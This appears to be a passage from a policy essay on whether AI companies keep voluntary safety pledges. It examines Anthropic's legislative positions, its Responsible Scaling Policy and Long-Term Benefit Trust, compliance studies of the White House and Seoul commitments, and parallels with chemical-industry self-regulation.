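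Anthropic had nevertheless asked California to give up the power to act before a disaster, a year after Amodei had asked Congress for tests before release. Amodei offers an explanation in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay he published on 10 June 2026. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, it was clear that AI might one day behave dangerously by itself or help people make biological weapons, but not how those risks would appear or how best to test for them. A law written too early could burden companies with pointless work and miss the real dangers. It seemed better to make companies disclose their safety procedures and tests first, and write stricter rules once the risks were clearer.

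That argument is sensible, and Amodei openly says he had mixed feelings about SB 1047. But the uncertainty he describes already existed when he told senators that models should have to pass tests. He seems to have become more cautious about legislation once there was a specific bill to consider, which is common and not always dishonest.

### Disclosure laws, state powers and donations

Anthropic endorsed SB 53, California's milder successor bill, on 8 September 2025, while legislators were still considering it and the endorsement could help. The bill would require little change at Anthropic, which already published similar safety plans to those it required.

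The company was slower to support New York's RAISE Act. In June 2025, when the bill was still stricter, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark complained that it was too broad and might hurt smaller companies. Anthropic supported the version that became law, which the governor had softened. It then backed Illinois's SB 315, and in 2026 it disagreed with other AI developers over a Massachusetts bill that called for annual outside safety audits. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* quotes a letter warning that "fragmented oversight" across the country would be an "unhappy result".

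Anthropic has been more consistent on preemption. In June 2025 Amodei wrote in the New York Times against the proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, which he called too blunt. A year later Anthropic (2026) set out terms for preemption in its Advanced AI Framework, a legislative proposal that accompanied his essay. The framework proposes that Congress override state laws only if it passes a federal regime at least as strict as the framework's strongest measures. Even then, federal law should displace only state rules on the matters it covers, such as testing models for catastrophic risks. A company that obeyed the federal rules could still be sued under state law.

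This would leave the states with more power than OpenAI's proposal of the same month would, and it would give Anthropic no immunity in return for compliance. If Congress passed a weak federal law with broad preemption, Anthropic would have to oppose it to be consistent, even though a single weak law would probably suit its business very well.

Anthropic also spends money on elections. In February 2026 it gave $20 million to Public First Action, the nonprofit behind the super PACs that supported Alex Bores. In his essay, Amodei promises "substantial financial backing" for Anthropic's proposals on model testing and on job losses.

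Like Meta, Anthropic is therefore helping to elect the legislators to whom it would defer. To its credit, the company made the gift in its own name. The candidates it supports want stricter rules for companies like Anthropic, so the gift does not look like an attempt to buy favours, but voters might reasonably prefer that no AI company chose its own regulators.

### An agency that could block a model

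By June 2026 Amodei thought disclosure alone was no longer enough. His main evidence was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose ability to find security flaws had alarmed banks, infrastructure operators and governments. He returned to the comparison he had made in 2023 and proposed an equivalent for AI of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must certify an aircraft design before airlines can fly it.

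Under the plan, a qualified third party would have to test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation authorised by the government. The government could then block or reverse the release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. The Institute for Security and Technology calls this sharply different from the blueprint OpenAI had published eight days earlier, because the evaluator in OpenAI's plan could not block a release. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), the idea went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering.

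The framework is weaker than the essay. Amodei writes that the government "should have the power to block or deter deployment". In the framework, Anthropic offers several ways to do this, which policymakers can mix and match, and suggests that they could begin with a lighter version. In the main version, an agency could act if it found one of four violations:

1. The company had not completed and published the required reports or evaluations.
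2. The outside evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
3. The evaluator did not get enough time or access.
4. The company's own risk assessment or the outside evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with the safeguards in use.

The agency could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the company put things right or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use. It would therefore act after a model's release, and its power to block releases would apply only to later models. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* describes Amodei's plan as an agency able to block a release immediately, from the first day, which fits the essay much better than the framework.

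Some of the optional safeguards would weaken the agency further. One would forbid it to act on its own assessment of the risk, so it would depend on what the evaluator found. Another would make it go to court for every remedy, though it could get temporary ones when a catastrophe was imminent. Companies would usually hire their own evaluators. Anthropic acknowledges that they might shop around for a lenient one, and suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign good ones at random in high-stakes cases. The agency could stop a dangerous model if Congress chose the strongest options, but under the weakest, a company could hire a lenient evaluator and the agency could do little about the result.

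Anthropic had good reason to want limits on the agency. The Pentagon had punished it a few months earlier. Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) reports that on 12 June, two days after the essay appeared, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Congress had not passed the kind of law Amodei wanted, so the order came with none of the protections he had proposed against arbitrary decisions. Anthropic could sincerely want both a regulator with a veto and a court to review that regulator's decisions.

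The pledge is untested because Congress has not created the agency. The best test would be a bill that contained the stronger options. If Anthropic supported it, Amodei's essay would deserve to be believed. Lobbying for the weaker options instead would show that the framework reflected what the company was actually willing to accept.

### Is it regulatory capture?

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gets rules that serve its own interests instead of the public's. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". A month later Yann LeCun, who was about to leave Meta, said the people spreading such fears wanted regulation to eliminate open models, which anyone can download and run.

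Their case has some force. Audits, like the certification that Hassabis proposed, would be easier for Anthropic to afford than for a start-up. Frightening claims about a product also advertise how powerful it is, and Amodei's strongest argument for the new agency was based on a model that only his company sold. The framework's harshest remedy requires a developer to restrict access to its model, which Anthropic can do from its own servers but which is impossible once a developer has released its model for anyone to download.

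The first point in Anthropic's defence is that it is well over the framework's thresholds, while nearly every start-up is far below them. The framework covers a developer only if it trains models with more than 10^25 computing operations and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Anthropic has also asked for roughly the opposite of what a company trying to capture its regulator would normally want, which is one mild federal law, protection from lawsuits and no interference from the states.

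Anthropic's proposal also conflicts with its business. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's investor prospectus, concludes that Anthropic's core plan is to have AI build better AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. The framework would have models tested for four dangers, one of which is automated research, so the agency Anthropic is asking for might one day obstruct the plan on which its profits depend.

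In the CBS interview, Amodei answered the charge of "safety theater" by saying that people can check some of the warnings now and will have to wait for the rest. That is fair, but true warnings can still be good marketing. Outsiders can't separate the motives, and the details of a bill matter more. The capture theory explains Anthropic's choice of subject better than it explains the terms Anthropic has asked for. It would explain the terms too if Anthropic expected Congress to reject them, since a company loses nothing by asking for a strict law that nobody will pass.

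### The promise to pause

While it waited for governments, Anthropic adopted its own rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, named after the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. A model reached the third level if it made catastrophic misuse substantially easier than a search engine or textbook would, or if it could act on its own to a limited degree. Each level required safeguards against theft and misuse. Anthropic would pause training more powerful models if its models' capabilities grew faster than it could put the safeguards in place.

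This was a promise about Anthropic's own conduct, not deference to others. But it was unusually specific, and management could not change it alone. The board had to approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to be independent of the company.

Anthropic never announced a pause under the policy. In May 2025 it could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, had reached the third level, so it released the model with that level's safeguards, which were ready. It had already loosened the promise in October 2024, when a new version of the policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed the same threshold without equivalent protection.

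On 24 February 2026, Anthropic removed its promise to pause. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic moved most of the strictest safeguards to the second category. It promised regular reports on the risks of its models, outside review of some of them, and a public list of safety goals on which it would grade itself. It said it would consider delaying development if it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

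Anthropic gave three main reasons. Tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, so thresholds that were meant to be clear proved ambiguous. The government had become hostile to regulation, so the binding rules that Anthropic had hoped would follow its example were not coming. And the highest levels required security that no company could achieve without help from governments or the rest of the industry. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that Anthropic stopping on its own would not help anyone if competitors were racing ahead. In his June essay, Amodei adds that fixed lists of requirements tend to go wrong because items that matter very little can take up 95 per cent of the work, while some of the biggest risks aren't on the list.

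Critics replied that the pause was valuable because it would apply when stopping was hard. Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too and could have foreseen that they would not wait. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had seen an early draft of the new policy. He praised its emphasis on openness but worried that without clear thresholds, the danger could rise gradually without triggering a warning.

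The critics are right that Anthropic did not keep its promise. People who joined or trusted the company because of the 2023 version had relied on a commitment that it dropped once it expected the commitment to hurt. Anthropic may still have been right to change the policy, since a pause by one company out of four or five might have slowed AI very little. To its credit, it published the change and argued for it openly.

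Anthropic has since repeated the position to investors. According to Mowshowitz, its prospectus shows that it will let outside evaluators work inside the company but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does. The federal law Anthropic proposes would not have prevented February's change. It would require a developer to publish a safety policy, follow it and describe how it may be modified. A company could still rewrite its policy before it became inconvenient.

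### A constitution from the public

In 2023, Anthropic worked with a nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project, on Collective Constitutional AI, an experiment in public input on Claude's constitution. They recruited roughly 1,000 participants, chosen to resemble the American adult population in age, sex, income and region. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on Polis, an online tool where people submit statements and vote on one another's.

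Polis sorted the participants into two groups by how they voted. To find statements that both groups liked, the team multiplied the share of one group that agreed by the share of the other. A statement with 80 per cent support in both groups scores 0.64, while one with 95 per cent in one group and 60 per cent in the other scores 0.57, although the average support is nearly the same. The team merged similar statements and turned the highest-scoring ones into a constitution.

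About half of the ideas in the public's constitution matched Anthropic's own. The public put more weight on balanced, objective answers and on making the model accessible to people with disabilities. Anthropic then trained one model on each constitution. The two did equally well in tests of language and mathematics, and people found them equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias in all nine social categories of a standard test, including age, race and disability.

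This was a good result for the public, since one thing improved and nothing got worse. Yet Anthropic used only one principle from the exercise in a product, a clause about respecting disability rights that it applied to Claude 3 in 2024. It wrote the much longer constitution of January 2026 itself, with comments from outside experts and earlier versions of Claude. Anthropic had never promised to adopt the public's version, so it broke no pledge. But when its chief executive was telling television viewers that nobody had elected him, the company already had a tested way to ask the public what rules it wanted.

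### The trust and the stock listing

Amodei worries that AI will become too powerful to entrust fully to either governments or companies, and he offers the Long-Term Benefit Trust as one check on his own company and its unelected executives. Anthropic set up the trust in 2023 and describes it as an independent body of five trustees with no financial interest in the company. The trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. A special class of stock lets them elect and remove directors, at first a minority of the board and later a majority.

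On 19 November 2026 Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus that Mowshowitz examined, describes five classes of stock:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (a single share) | 50.1% of the general vote, including elections for directors the trust doesn't choose |
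| T | The trust (a single share) | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it |

On paper, the trust kept its main power. Investors can't outvote it, and its share never expires. The founders gained control of almost everything else shareholders decide, and they keep it no matter how much of their stock they give away. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains that if a majority of founders can't agree on how to use their special share, its votes split the same way as the public's. The share disappears once the founders' joint company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

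The trust's right to choose most of Anthropic's directors did not guarantee it a majority on the board. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), six weeks before the listing the trust could fill four of the seven seats but had left one empty, so the board had three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. The shareholders' directors included Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the company's president. The chief executive broke ties, so Amodei could have cast the deciding vote if the trust's directors had disagreed with management.

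*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the trust has no authority over strategy or daily management. The trust can't stop a release, but the directors it appoints could, and they could also dismiss Dario Amodei. Two of those directors, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, make up the board's safety and risk committee. But the trust's control makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which exempts it from having a fully independent committee to nominate directors. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee.

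The trustees are distinguished, but none of the four in office at the time of the filing is known mainly for work on AI safety. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs a global health organisation, and Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke used to head the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety one. That may matter less than it seems, because deciding whether to trust a chief executive takes judgment and nerve more than technical skill. Independence matters more, and the trustees are on friendly terms with Amodei, the chief executive they oversee. He thanks Shah, Fontaine and Narasimhan for commenting on drafts of his June essay.

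In *As Anthropic Goes Public*, Stokel-Walker (2026) asks who gets to say no when the company's mission and its commercial interests conflict. He recalls the OpenAI directors who tried to in 2023 and lost after Altman's staff threatened to leave. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as allowing the founders and employees to overrule the trust by voting together, in which case the staff would not need to make such a threat.

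Some such override is reasonable, since five people who choose their own successors could also make bad decisions, and nobody elected them either. But the founders are the people the trust most needs to restrain, and the employees own stock whose value depends on the company's growth. Anthropic has kept its promise to let the trust choose directors. As far as outsiders know, the trust has never tried to enforce a decision the founders opposed, so its power to do so is untested.

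## What studies of corporate promises have found

A few groups of researchers have checked every signatory of a set of commitments against the same list, which gives a better idea of how often companies keep their word than famous cases can. Nearly all of these commitments concern a company's own conduct, such as testing a model or protecting it from theft, and none of the studies measures how often a company let somebody else decide. The findings are still relevant to pledges to defer to others, because a company that drops an inconvenient promise about its own conduct would have similar reasons to take back a decision it had given away.

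### The White House commitments

In August 2025, Wang and colleagues published scores for the sixteen companies that had signed the White House's voluntary commitments. On average, the companies had published proof that they met 53.3 per cent of the 30 requirements. OpenAI did best with 83.3 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80 per cent and Google with 76.7 per cent. Apple came last with 13.3 per cent.

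Two researchers scored each answer independently. They agreed about three quarters of the time and settled their disagreements with their co-authors. Vague wording caused many of these. For example, Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms makes child sexual exploitation harder to detect.

The companies had promised public reports under only one of the eight commitments, so they could have fulfilled the other seven without disclosing it. Wang and colleagues still gave no credit for undisclosed compliance, because the companies had made high-profile promises and had spoken in favour of transparency. The rule also treats companies equally, since each controls what it publishes.

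The rule is least fair for the security of model weights, because publishing every precaution could help a thief. That commitment scored lowest. The study's summary gives its average as 17 per cent, with eleven companies at zero, but the results section gives 22.9 per cent. The figures differ because the summary lists Palantir, a data-analysis company, at zero, while the detailed table gives it full marks. If the table is right, only ten companies scored zero.

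The companies' highest average score, 92.2 per cent, was for the commitment to mark AI-made audio and images as such. Half of the companies don't make models that produce audio or images, so they passed automatically. Without this commitment, the overall average would drop to about 47 per cent.

Companies did best on requirements that involved little sacrifice. All sixteen reported what their models could do, which also serves as advertising, and all had joined a government-run consortium on AI safety. But only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government, and only Google and Inflection, a chatbot company, could show that they had given their trust and safety teams real power.

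The first seven signatories averaged 69 per cent, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 44.6 per cent. The more serious companies may have signed first, or large companies may publish more. The study didn't compare signatories with companies that didn't sign, so it can't show whether the White House commitments changed any company's behaviour.

### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025, and four more joined later. Each framework was to set out which risks the company would consider intolerable and what it would do if a model came close to them. The signatories also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" in extreme cases.

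Twelve companies had published a frontier AI safety policy by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight signatories that had not, including all three Chinese ones. So 60 per cent of the signatories had published a policy, which was the easiest of their promises to keep.

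*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve documents on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Firm commitments ("we will") scored higher than tentative ones ("we may consider"). The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups. The group on risk governance, which covers who makes decisions and who can challenge them, is the most relevant to deference.

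| Company | Overall score | Risk governance |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% |
| Nvidia | 16% | 23% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% |

These scores are very low partly because the standard is high. Airlines and nuclear plants have had decades to develop their procedures, and Stelling and colleagues intended the criteria as a goal. But a company that copied the best existing commitment on each criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median, so much of the shortfall is a matter of choice. G42, an Abu Dhabi company, scored surprisingly well, though the researchers disclose that their organisation, SaferAI, helped write its framework. A company further from the frontier may also find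 strict promises easier to make because it doesn't expect to need them soon.

The companies promised outsiders very little power. None of the twelve committed to letting outside evaluators write their reports without interference. G42 promised annual external audits of whether it followed its framework. Anthropic promised outside reviews, about once a year, of whether it had followed its procedures, but not of whether the procedures worked. Under OpenAI's framework, a board committee can review management's decisions and the board can reverse them. This is a real check, though management can act without consulting the company's internal safety advisers.

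Stelling and colleagues scored the promises in the documents, not whether the companies kept them. Promises and conduct can differ widely, as they did at xAI. In February 2025 the company published a draft framework with specific limits on dangerous capabilities. In July it released Grok 4, a model that exceeded the draft's limits on hacking, without the usual report on its safety tests. In August it published a final framework that dropped those limits, along with a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards, and changed "would" to "may" in several places.

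A company that changes its framework may be fixing a bad design rather than retreating from a promise. Stelling and colleagues credit Anthropic for explaining at length why it removed the promise to pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which xAI did not do for its own changes. An explanation lets outsiders judge whether the company learned something or just found the promise inconvenient.

### Grades for whole companies

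The Future of Life Institute, the campaign group behind the 2023 open letter that asked for a pause in AI development, grades companies on more than their documents. For its *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), seven experts reviewed nine companies on 37 indicators, including test results, whistleblower protections and the companies' survey answers. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades.

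Anthropic came first in the 2026 AI Safety Index with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). xAI, the Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives the top three scores as 2.66, 2.28 and 2.01 and warns that they don't certify how safely any particular model works. Mistral came last even though it had signed the Seoul commitments, so signing them was a poor predictor of a company's grade.

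The experts found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous, which is the experts' most important finding for deference pledges. Some of the companies now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. The institute also concludes that reassuring statements by the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI don't match their companies' commercial conduct or positions on legislation.

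That second conclusion bears on whether executives mean what they say about outside rules, but it is a panel's judgment, not a count of kept and broken pledges. One of the seven experts founded Encode, which has fought OpenAI over California's AI laws, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell how much any one member affected the result. The evidence also stops on 3 June 2026, before OpenAI endorsed four California bills in September. The retreat from the promises to pause is much harder to dispute, because the companies published the changes themselves.

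### The chemical industry's promise

AI companies' promises are only a few years old, and nobody has a good measure of how safe their models are. The American chemical industry has a longer record, and its emissions can be measured. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. The industry's main trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a set of principles and more than 100 management practices that every member had to adopt.

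The association relied on members to assess themselves, an approach one of its board members described as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". It could expel a company that persistently ignored the code, but had never done so when the best-known study of the programme came out in 2000.

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, by King and Lenox, compared members with other American chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. King and Lenox used official reports of toxic emissions from 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies, and gave more weight to more poisonous chemicals. Because bigger plants emit more and some products are dirtier to make, they estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit, then scored each plant by how far it was above or below that figure.

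Members were dirtier than comparable companies when the programme began, and then improved more slowly. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. Non-members began improving faster after 1990, while members continued at roughly the same rate as before.

This doesn't prove that joining made a company worse. When King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between companies, the negative effect was no longer statistically significant, partly because few companies joined or left during those years. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly, which would have made them look dirtier. The safer conclusion is that the programme did not make its members clean up faster than non-members, even though that was one of its main purposes.

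Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership in the self-regulation programme reduced accidents by 69.3 per cent, or about three a year for every 100 plants. Because careful companies might have been more likely to join, the researchers looked at companies that regulators had pressed over pollution. That pressure made a company more likely to join but, they argue, had no direct effect on accidents. This assumption is open to doubt, because a company in trouble with one regulator may become more careful in general. When the researchers instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimated reduction was less than a quarter as large, though still worthwhile.

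The same two economists also studied pollution in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013). Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) group that work with King and Lenox's among the studies that found voluntary programmes "counter-productive". So the programme seems to have prevented accidents without reducing pollution. Companies may have kept the part of the promise that also served them, since an explosion destroys a company's own plant, while much of the harm from pollution falls on the neighbours.

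King reports in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that the industry at first resisted his findings, then brought in outside inspectors and a way to discipline members. From 2005 the programme required every participant to get independent certification, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*. King's later research suggests that members became more likely to have systems that reduced toxic waste. He has an interest in showing that his own study helped, but he was also the programme's best-known critic, which makes his praise somewhat more credible.

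### The Business Roundtable's statement

In August 2019, 181 chief executives signed a statement by the Business Roundtable, an American lobby group, committing them to serve customers, employees, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders. The statement came closer to deference than the chemical code did, because it seemed to give people other than shareholders a claim on the company, though it gave them no vote.

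The legal scholars Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita asked the signatories' companies who had approved the decision to sign. Of the 48 that answered, only one said its board had. Boards normally approve major changes of policy, so Bebchuk and Tallarita concluded that most of the executives didn't expect the statement to change much. The executives could reply that they already treated these groups well. The accounting scholars Aneesh Raghunandan and Shivaram Rajgopal tested that defence by comparing signatories with other companies in the same industries, and found that the signatories broke environmental and labour laws more often. Large, prominent companies may attract more inspections, which could explain some of the difference, but the result doesn't support the idea that the signatories were unusually considerate.

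### When a promise is worth keeping

Economists would first ask what a company loses by breaking a promise. If it loses nothing, the promise is what they call "cheap talk", and sincere and insincere companies can say the same thing. Cheap talk can still be informative when the speaker and the listener want the same outcome, because the speaker has no reason to mislead, but it becomes less informative as their interests diverge.

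Suppose Pellam, an invented company that sells chatbot tutors, has promised not to release a new tutor until an outside laboratory approves it. The laboratory asks for three more months of tests, which would cost Pellam $3 million in sales. If schools learned that Pellam had broken its promise, they would cancel $10 million of business, but there is only a 20 per cent chance that they would find out. Breaking the promise would therefore cost $2 million on average, which is less than the $3 million cost of keeping it, so a company that cared only about money would break it.

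| Situation | Cost of waiting | Chance that schools find out | Loss if they do | Average cost of breaking the promise | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The laboratory keeps its findings private | $3m | 20% | $10m | $2m | Break it |
| The laboratory publishes its findings | $3m | 100% | $10m | $10m | Keep it |
| It publishes, but a rival is about to release a similar tutor | $20m | 100% | $10m | $10m | Break it |
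| The same, but Pellam has signed a contract to pay schools $15m if it breaks its word | $20m | 100% | $25m | $25m | Keep it |

The contract in the last row is a costly signal because a company that planned to release the tutor anyway would expect to pay $15 million, while a company that means to wait would pay nothing. If Pellam offers such a contract, schools learn something about its intentions that they could not learn from a speech. They still need to watch how much Pellam would lose by waiting, because it would break its promise and pay the penalty if that loss exceeded $25 million.

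This theory predicts that pledges last when they are cheap to keep, or when outsiders can see a breach and penalize the company for it. It also predicts that companies will break them at the worst time, when a competitor is close behind and a lot of money depends on the decision. The retreat from promises to pause fits this well, since stopping work on a model is one of the most expensive things an AI company can promise. The White House study also fits well, because companies did best on the cheapest requirements.

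The theory leaves out executives who keep an expensive promise because they think they should. Anthropic's refusal to drop its two limits for the Pentagon, for example, is hard to explain by expected profit alone. But outsiders can't count on such executives, because they leave and boards replace them.

### Keeping the form and losing the substance

Sociologists have a different explanation, which doesn't require anyone to calculate or lie. In 1977 John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt policies and committees partly because outsiders expect them to. When these get in the way of daily work, the organisation keeps them for appearances and carries on as before, a practice known as decoupling.

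The chemical industry's code made this easy because it prescribed actions without setting targets for results. For example, it required "ongoing reduction" of waste without giving an amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could satisfy this by using less paper in its offices. They also describe membership as a "smoke screen" because clean and dirty companies can both claim it, which makes them harder to tell apart.

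Decoupling and cheap talk lead to different predictions. Under cheap talk, a company will drop its promise when keeping it becomes burdensome, whereas a decoupled promise can last for decades because keeping it never does. The council keeps meeting and the company keeps publishing its annual report, but neither changes a decision that management cares about. One can test for decoupling by looking for a decision that went against management's wishes. By that standard, the sixteen White House signatories' membership of a safety consortium is very little evidence, and the two companies that empowered their safety teams did something more valuable.

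A hollow policy can also become real over time, because companies hire people to run it, those people start to believe in it, and executives are embarrassed when others in the industry do better. Responsible Care's supporters expected this. The record suggests they were too optimistic about how quickly it would happen without inspections, but the later reforms would have been harder if the programme had not existed. An advisory body with little power may therefore be worth keeping if outsiders can see what it asks for and how the company responds.

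### Promising in order to avoid a law

Companies may also regulate themselves so that governments won't. Nash studied environmental codes across American trade associations and found that they emerged only in industries that the public and the government distrusted. The chemical association's original purpose was to protect its members from harmful regulation. But each company has a reason to let the others make the effort. Lenox (2004) explains in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that when self-regulation fails, the whole industry often suffers, not just the company that cheated.

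On this theory, promises appear when a law looks likely and weaken when that threat passes. Companies made the White House commitments two months after Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency, and said they would keep them until regulations on the same issues took effect. By May 2025 the threat had mostly passed. Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (2025) noted that Trump had repealed President Biden's order on AI and that Congress was considering a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. That May, Altman told senators that a European-style system of prior approval would be disastrous. In 2026, as the public turned against AI, OpenAI began to endorse binding rules again.

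The timing fits this explanation, but other things changed too, including competition from China and the abilities of the models. Amazon and Microsoft don't fit it, because they have kept facial recognition from American police departments for more than six years even though Congress has rarely looked close to passing a law.

Research on lobbying has not established whether promises delay laws. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues read 100 news articles and identified 249 instances of tactics that help AI companies shape or escape regulation. The claim that regulation stifles innovation was among the most common justifications. They classified these tactics but did not measure their effect, so their count can't show what governments would have done without them.

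The threat of a law can also make a promise work. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, American nuclear operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. King and Lenox cite research by Joseph Rees, who considers the institute highly successful and calls the federal nuclear regulator the "gorilla in the closet". The institute has twice shown its assessment of a plant to the regulator, which in one case ordered the plant to shut down. The chemical association had no comparable threat behind it in the 1990s.

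California has begun to back AI companies' frameworks in a similar way. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework and can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of it, though Stelling and colleagues say it is unclear what would count as a violation. A million dollars is very little to a company that could earn billions by releasing a model early, and the publicity from a state lawsuit might hurt it more. The fine also gives companies a reason to write "may" instead of "will", since nobody can sue a company for failing to do what it only said it may do.
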